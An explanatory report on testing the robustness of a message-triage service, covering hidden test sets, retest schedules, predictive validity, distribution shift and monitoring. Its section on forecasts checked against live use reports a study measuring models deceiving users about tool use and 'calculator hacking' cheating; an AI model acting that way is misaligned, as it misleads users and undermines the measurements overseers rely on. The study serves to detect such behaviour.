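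The same percentage can mean different things in different toolkits. Suppose one toolkit alters 10% of words and another alters each letter with a probability of 10%. In a message of 20 five-letter words, the first alters two words and the second alters about eight, because each word has a 41% chance ($1 - 0.9^5$) of at least one error. TextFlint, the toolkit from Gui and colleagues, has separate changes called "Keyboard", "Typos" and "Ocr", each with its own settings, and uses default values for any settings the tester leaves out. A tester who records only the name of the change may therefore be unable to repeat the result if a later release alters those defaults.

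Recording the random seed helps only if nothing else changes. Many programs draw their random numbers in sequence, so deleting one message from the list can change the typos in every later message. The safest approach is to save the altered messages themselves.

### Public and hidden test messages

If the test messages are public, anyone can look for wrong labels, invalid changes and bugs. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, could raise their objection because they could see that every number was prime. But suppliers can train on public messages, on purpose or because the messages end up in text collected from the web. For this reason, Chen and colleagues tested programming with the 50 newest easy problems on a practice site.

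Hidden messages prevent this kind of training, but outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. They also don't stay hidden for long, because the tester has to send them to the supplier's API, and the supplier may keep them in its logs. A supplier can also exploit a hidden test without seeing it, if it gets a score for every attempt. Suppose it submits 20 equally good versions of its service, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a test of 300 messages. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 93% by luck.

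The company can use both kinds of messages:

1. Publish a fixed set of, say, 500 messages with their altered versions, and use it in every round.
2. Before each round, take 1,000 new messages from the log, label them and keep them private. Publish a hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the messages later.
3. Once the supplier has named the version it wants tested, draw a new seed and run the published perturbation code on the new messages.
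4. Test both sets in the same period, and report the results separately.
5. Publish the hidden messages after the round and never use them as hidden messages again.

If the performance drop on the public set shrinks from six points to two but stays at six on the hidden set, the supplier has probably trained on the public messages. New messages may also be harder or easier than last year's. The company can check this by running the previous version of the service on them, if the supplier still offers it. The company also needs to search for new adversarial inputs in each round, because reused ones can miss most of the errors.

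### When to test again

The company should always run a full test before tenants depend on a change it has made itself, such as a new prompt, threshold, spelling corrector or model. The same applies to a new version that the supplier announces or a move to another route.

After an unannounced change, the company can start with the fixed public set, since comparing results on the same messages requires fewer of them. If the labels have changed more than they do between identical runs, the company should run a full test. A small difference in total accuracy doesn't justify skipping that test, as GPT-3.5's medical answers show. If new kinds of tenants or problems appear, the company needs new source messages, even if the service is the same. If only the judge changes, the company just needs to rescore the stored replies, old and new, with the new judge.

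The company also needs to test the service on a schedule, because it won't notice every change. ISO/IEC leave the frequency to the risk assessment, which can use the costs from the last section. Suppose an update raises the share of urgent messages missed from 0.5% to 5%. With a check every 30 days, the change goes unnoticed for 15 days on average. About 41 urgent messages arrive in that time, and the service misses about two more of them than before, at a cost of roughly £3,700. A weekly check would cut that to under £900. Labelling a fixed set of 500 messages costs far less than the difference, so the company should run that set every week. It should run the full test, with newly labelled messages and human reviewers, only once a year and when the weekly check finds a change.

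## How far test results predict reliability in use

A company can test its service every week, get the same result each time and still not know how often the service will fail real tenants. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast something outside the test, in this case the error rate on real messages. To show that a robustness test has it, researchers would need three measurements from many services that do the same job:

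1. A robustness score, fixed before anyone knows how the service performs in use.
2. The later error rate on a random sample of real messages, labelled by people who can't see the service's answers.
3. Ordinary accuracy on unaltered messages, to check that the robustness score adds something to it.

It is easy to forget the third. Suppose robustness scores correlate with accuracy in use at 0.72, which looks impressive. But ordinary accuracy correlates with accuracy in use at 0.90, and with the robustness scores at 0.80. The partial correlation removes the part that ordinary accuracy already explains. With $R$ for robustness, $F$ for accuracy in use (the field) and $A$ for ordinary accuracy, it is

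$$\frac{r_{RF} - r_{RA}\,r_{AF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RA}^2)(1-r_{AF}^2)}} = \frac{0.72 - 0.80 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.19}} = 0.$$

The company would then have learned nothing new from the robustness test. If the first correlation were 0.85 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.5, but ten services would be too few to establish it, because the 95% interval would run from −0.25 to 0.87. With 30 services, the interval would run from 0.16 to 0.73, but few companies use 30 services for the same job. A cheaper design is to send the same real messages to many services and act on the answers of only one.

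Studies of this design seem to be very rare, if there are any. In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to connect robustness to artificial changes in text with robustness to natural ones. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains, the usual argument for trusting a test score assumes a large enough test set and unseen data drawn at random. That argument doesn't apply to messages that a program has misspelled, because they aren't a random sample of what tenants will send.

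### Forecasts checked against live use

The most closely related study, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), concerns misbehaviour rather than robustness. It aimed to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, for example by deceiving users about its use of tools. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted the misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations with the new model.

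Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others, so last month's rates may predict this month's quite well. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts with a guess that rates would not change. The forecasts were closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. Rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the forecasts were closer for eight of these.

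OpenAI's older tests use prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. For changes of that size, these tests predicted the right direction 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations. Robustness testers also tend to collect difficult inputs, and this result is a reason to be cautious about forecasting from them.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behaved, rather than changes in what users wrote. This is another reason for the maintenance company to test the complete service, not just the model.

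*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares test scores with live experiments on a chat assistant. A model scored each version of the assistant on 4,832 fixed examples, and a formula fitted to earlier experiments converted the difference between two versions' scores into a forecast of user engagement. The researchers then tested the formula, unchanged, on eight later experiments containing 113 comparisons between a new version and a control. The forecasts had an F1 score of 81.1% and never predicted the wrong direction when the live result was clear. The raw scores had an F1 score of 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

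Calibrating a test score against live results can therefore make it much more useful. However, many of the 113 comparisons shared a version, so they provide less evidence than 113 independent comparisons would, and the researchers had not fixed their analysis plan in advance. The forecasts also worked best when the two versions differed in general capability, and a simple accuracy test might have done as well in those cases.

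Engagement doesn't measure correctness either, since a tenant who writes again because the service misunderstood her would look engaged. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues more generally that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for the human outcomes a system is supposed to improve. For the company, that outcome is an engineer arriving in time, which depends both on the label and on whether the engineer's phone is on.

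### Text from a different source

Researchers have studied natural distribution shift far more than live error rates. In a natural shift, the text in use differs from the training text for ordinary reasons, such as a new medium, a later date or a specialist subject. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) contrasts this with synthetic shift, which includes typos added by a program and adversarial searches. If models that did well under synthetic shift also did well under natural shift, that would be indirect evidence that robustness tests predict reliability.

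Image recognition has the most direct comparisons. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses a measure called effective robustness, which allows for ordinary accuracy. The researchers fitted a line to the results of standard models to show what accuracy on shifted images to expect from a given ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is how far it scores above that line:

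$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{shifted}} - \text{line}(A_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

Suppose a service has 90% ordinary accuracy, and the line predicts that it will score 80% on dictated messages. If it scores 84%, its effective robustness is four percentage points. In the image study, results on some artificial changes predicted results on natural shifts better than others, but none correlated highly with results on all the natural shifts.

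Choosing the changes in a test carefully can make its results a better predictor of reliability. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that prediction depends on how many categories of change a test covers, how evenly it covers them and how many changes it contains. Test sets designed around these factors predicted robustness to natural corruptions better than existing ones. This evidence also comes from neural networks for images, but it suggests that a text test containing only ten kinds of typo is badly balanced.

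For text, *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets covering five tasks. For each task, a model is trained on one large dataset and tested on three from other sources. The table shows how accurately two models labelled text as positive, negative or neutral. One is a T5 model from Google trained on Amazon reviews, and the other is GPT-3.5, which was given only instructions.

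| Test text | T5-large | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Tweets (SemEval) | 49.9% | 68.3% |
| Sentences chosen or written to be hard (DynaSent) | 47.4% | 74.5% |

A company that chose between these models by their scores on Amazon reviews would have picked the one that did much worse on tweets. The drops in score are larger than a typical change in the source of the text would cause, because the researchers favoured datasets on which T5 did badly. On Yelp reviews, which BOSS leaves out, the same T5 model scored 89.3%. GPT-3.5's training data may also have included some of the test text.

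The researchers then checked whether ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy when the models are similar. They varied model size, the amount of training and the number of examples, and found several patterns:

- For sentiment, finding names and most toxicity datasets, shifted accuracy rose in a straight line with ordinary accuracy, but more slowly. The gap between the two therefore grew as models improved.
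- For question answering, it rose slowly up to a turning point and then much faster.
- For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it mostly fell at first and then rose.
- For toxic comments altered by adversarial attacks, it fell steadily as ordinary accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the models had learned shortcuts which the attacks removed.

Ordinary accuracy is sometimes a good predictor of reliability in use, but in other cases it is misleading. Where it predicts well, a robustness test has to predict better to be worth running.

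BOSS also provides some evidence that training on artificial edits does little to improve accuracy on text from new sources. One of the training methods, EDA, adds copies of the training texts with random deletions, swaps and synonyms. This changed sentiment accuracy on the three shifted datasets by less than two points, lowering it on two and raising it on one.

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, covers natural shifts in language and other fields. Its datasets include medical images and online comments, according to *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025). Benchmarks like BOSS and WILDS can show how well a model performs on data from new sources, but their datasets are fixed and come from sources that researchers chose, while a live service has to handle whatever its users send.

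### Changes of style in medical messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to the ways real patients write. It used cancer patients' questions, written partly by GPT-4, and health questions from Reddit, and made nine changes meant to keep the medical facts the same. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version. Llama-3-8B, one of the four, was also used to record whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other resource.

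The table shows some of the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the variation between repeated runs on the original messages.

| Change to the message | Recommendation changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| More colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

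Overall accuracy did not change, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the extra errors that left patients without care. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. In a separate experiment with simulated conversations, the changes lowered diagnostic accuracy by about seven points on average.

In their 2026 triage study, by contrast, Gourabathina and colleagues found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that altering the messages often made this worse. The two studies took some of their patient messages from the same sources and made several of the same kinds of change, but they used different models and reference answers. Since tests this similar can point to opposite risks, neither reliably predicts which errors a particular clinic will see.

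Both studies used language models to write the changes in tone, and neither followed patients who acted on the advice. Human readers can at least show which changes ought to matter. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes 7,200 human readings of clinical texts alongside 28,800 by language models, but reading a case for a study is different from treating a patient. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, which are "pretty far" from tasks like judging how severe a case is.

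### Adversarial searches for particular users

An unrestricted adversarial search may change the spelling, vocabulary and grammar of a message at once. This can produce a sentence that no tenant would write, and if the service fails on it, it is hard to tell which group of users the failure affects. Tan and colleagues propose restricting the search to one "dimension" of real variation, such as the grammar of people who speak another language at home.

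The tester first turns the dimension into a distribution, a source from which software can draw realistic versions of a message. For each source input $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, the software draws a set of versions $C_i$. If $S$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two scores over $n$ messages are

$$\text{average case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname*{mean}_{x' \in C_i} S(y_i, f(x')), \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in C_i} S(y_i, f(x')).$$

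If a service answers three of a message's four versions correctly, the message contributes 0.75 to the average-case score and 0 to the worst-case score. The average-case score is a fair forecast of reliability in use only if the test software samples each version about as often as users would write it. Tan and colleagues call the worst-case score a lower bound on performance for the dimension tested, but it covers only the versions that the software sampled.

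They recommend setting a limit on the gap between the two scores, and consulting the people affected when choosing the dimensions. Their example is software that marks school essays in Singapore, where many students don't speak English at home. Grammar should affect a student's mark in a grammar test but not in a history essay. Teachers and linguists can help decide which differences matter, and a student union can represent the students. The maintenance company could consult a tenants' association.

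This brings the test closer to real use, but it doesn't prove that the scores predict reliability. Tan and colleagues doubt whether anyone can guarantee that a program imitating African American English will produce only sentences that speakers of the dialect would write.

### Weighting errors by traffic

To forecast the overall error rate, the company needs to know how common each kind of message is. If $w_k$ is the share of messages of kind $k$, and $e_k$ is the error rate on them, the estimate is $\sum_k w_k e_k$. Suppose the log and the tests give these figures:

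| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88% | 10% | 8.8 points |
| Misspelled | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| Dictated | 2% | 30% | 0.6 points |
| All messages | 100% | | 10.9% |

A plain average of the three error rates is 18.3%, because it counts dictated messages as a third of the traffic. A company that used that average might reject a service that meets its limit.

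But the overall error rate of 10.9% is a poor guide for a tenant who always dictates, perhaps because of arthritis or poor eyesight. The service gets 30% of her messages wrong. The supplier also has little reason to help her if it is judged on the overall rate. Cutting errors on dictated messages from 30% to 10% would lower that rate by 0.4 points, but so would cutting errors on clean messages from 10% to about 9.5%. The company should therefore set a separate limit on the error rate for people who dictate.

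The error rate for dictated messages is also harder to measure. If the 30% comes from 15 errors in 50 messages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. This hardly affects the overall estimate, because dictated messages would still contribute between about 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points. It matters more to the tenants who dictate, because the service could mislabel anywhere from about one in five of their messages to almost one in two.

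The weights also depend on which messages the forecast covers. People may be more likely to dictate in an emergency, when their hands are full. If 8% of urgent messages are dictated, 12% are misspelled and 80% are clean, the same error rates give a forecast of 12.2% for urgent messages. The company should also measure the error rates on urgent messages separately, because errors on those messages do it the most harm.

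### What the estimate leaves out

The forecast assumes that the table lists every kind of message that matters. Many phones can now rewrite a message to sound more polite, so "Water pouring through ceiling, help!" might become "I would be grateful if someone could look into some water coming through the ceiling." Suppose 3% of all messages are rewritten this way and the company has counted them as clean. If the service gets 40% of them wrong, the true overall error rate is 11.8%.

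Combined problems can also reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose typos lower accuracy by five points and quoted email threads lower it by eight. Together they could easily lower it by 25 points, rather than the 13 a tester might expect, because the service may rely on the clearly written old message when the new one is misspelled.

Users also change. The company may take over a building full of students, and tenants may learn that the word "flood" brings an engineer and start using it for puddles. Rates of misbehaviour can change a lot even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that they often varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next, though changes to OpenAI's instructions may explain part of this.

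Finally, the supplier may tune its service to the test. If it trains the service on typos generated by the company's program and halves the error rate on misspelled messages in the test, the forecast falls from 10.9% to about 10.2%, but the improvement may not extend to typos made by people. Testing on hidden messages won't reveal this if the same program misspells them, so the company also needs a hidden set of messages with real typos.

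### Finding failures after launch

Complaints are a poor measure of errors because many tenants never complain, and those who do may wait for weeks. The company should have staff label a random sample of real messages each month without seeing the service's labels. Missed emergencies are rare, so a random sample will contain few of them. Staff can label a larger share of the risky messages, as long as they correct for the oversampling when they estimate the error rate.

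Suppose the service labels 1,600 messages "not urgent" in a month. Staff read all 200 that mention water, gas, smoke or electricity, and a random fifth of the other 1,400. They find two missed emergencies in the first group and one in the second. Each message from the second group stands for five, so the estimate for the month is

$$2 + 1 \times 5 = 7 \text{ missed emergencies.}$$

Applying the raw rate of 3 in 480 to all 1,600 messages would give 10. (Seven is still a rough figure, because five of them rest on a single message.)

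The company can check the input for changes in message length, the share of misspelled words and the number of messages in other languages without labelling anything. According to the ISO/IEC draft, monitoring is meant to verify that the domain in use is still compatible with the one the organisation tested. A jump in any of these measures is a reason to label more messages. The service's own confidence is a less reliable warning. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models' estimates of their own uncertainty can become much worse on unfamiliar data.

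New versions need monitoring from the start. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the usual tests on a new prompt, then giving it 5–10% of the traffic for 24 to 48 hours and going back to the old one if results get worse. This can catch faults that the tests missed, but it is better suited to large services. At 20,000 messages a year, a tenth of the company's traffic over two days is about 11 messages, of which probably no more than one is urgent. The company would learn more by sending every message to both versions for a month and having staff read those on which the two disagree. It would continue to act on the old version's labels during that time. It would still need the random sample to find errors that both versions make.

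Users can also report problems that nobody thought to measure. For large systems, Tan and colleagues suggest community juries, in which people likely to be affected describe their difficulties. They suggest online forms for smaller teams. The company also needs a phone number for reports, since a tenant who struggles to write to the service may struggle with a form.

When any of these methods finds an error, the company can turn it into a test:

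1. Have people who can't see the service's label agree on the right one.
2. Look for similar messages in the log, to see whether the error is part of a pattern and how common the pattern is.
3. Write down the pattern as a new kind of change, with a share of traffic and an expected behaviour.
4. Collect real examples and, if there are too few, generate more and have people check them.
5. Give the supplier some of the examples to help it fix the fault, and keep others back to check that the fix works.
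6. Add the new kind of change to the company's fitted list, but not to the fixed public set.

The company should also compare each forecast with what happened. Suppose monitoring finds an error rate of 12.3% where the test predicted 10.9%. The traffic turned out to be 80% clean, 14% misspelled and 6% dictated, and the service got 18% of the misspelled messages wrong instead of 15%. Using the new shares with the old error rates gives

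$$0.80 \times 10\% + 0.14 \times 15\% + 0.06 \times 30\% = 11.9\%.$$

So the change in traffic accounts for 1.0 point of the 1.4-point gap, and the other 0.4 arises because real typos do more harm than the artificial ones. The company can correct for the change in traffic by updating the weights, but to close the rest of the gap it needs more realistic typos in its test. If several companies used the same test and published their forecasts, outcomes and ordinary accuracy, researchers could start to work out how well robustness scores predict reliability.
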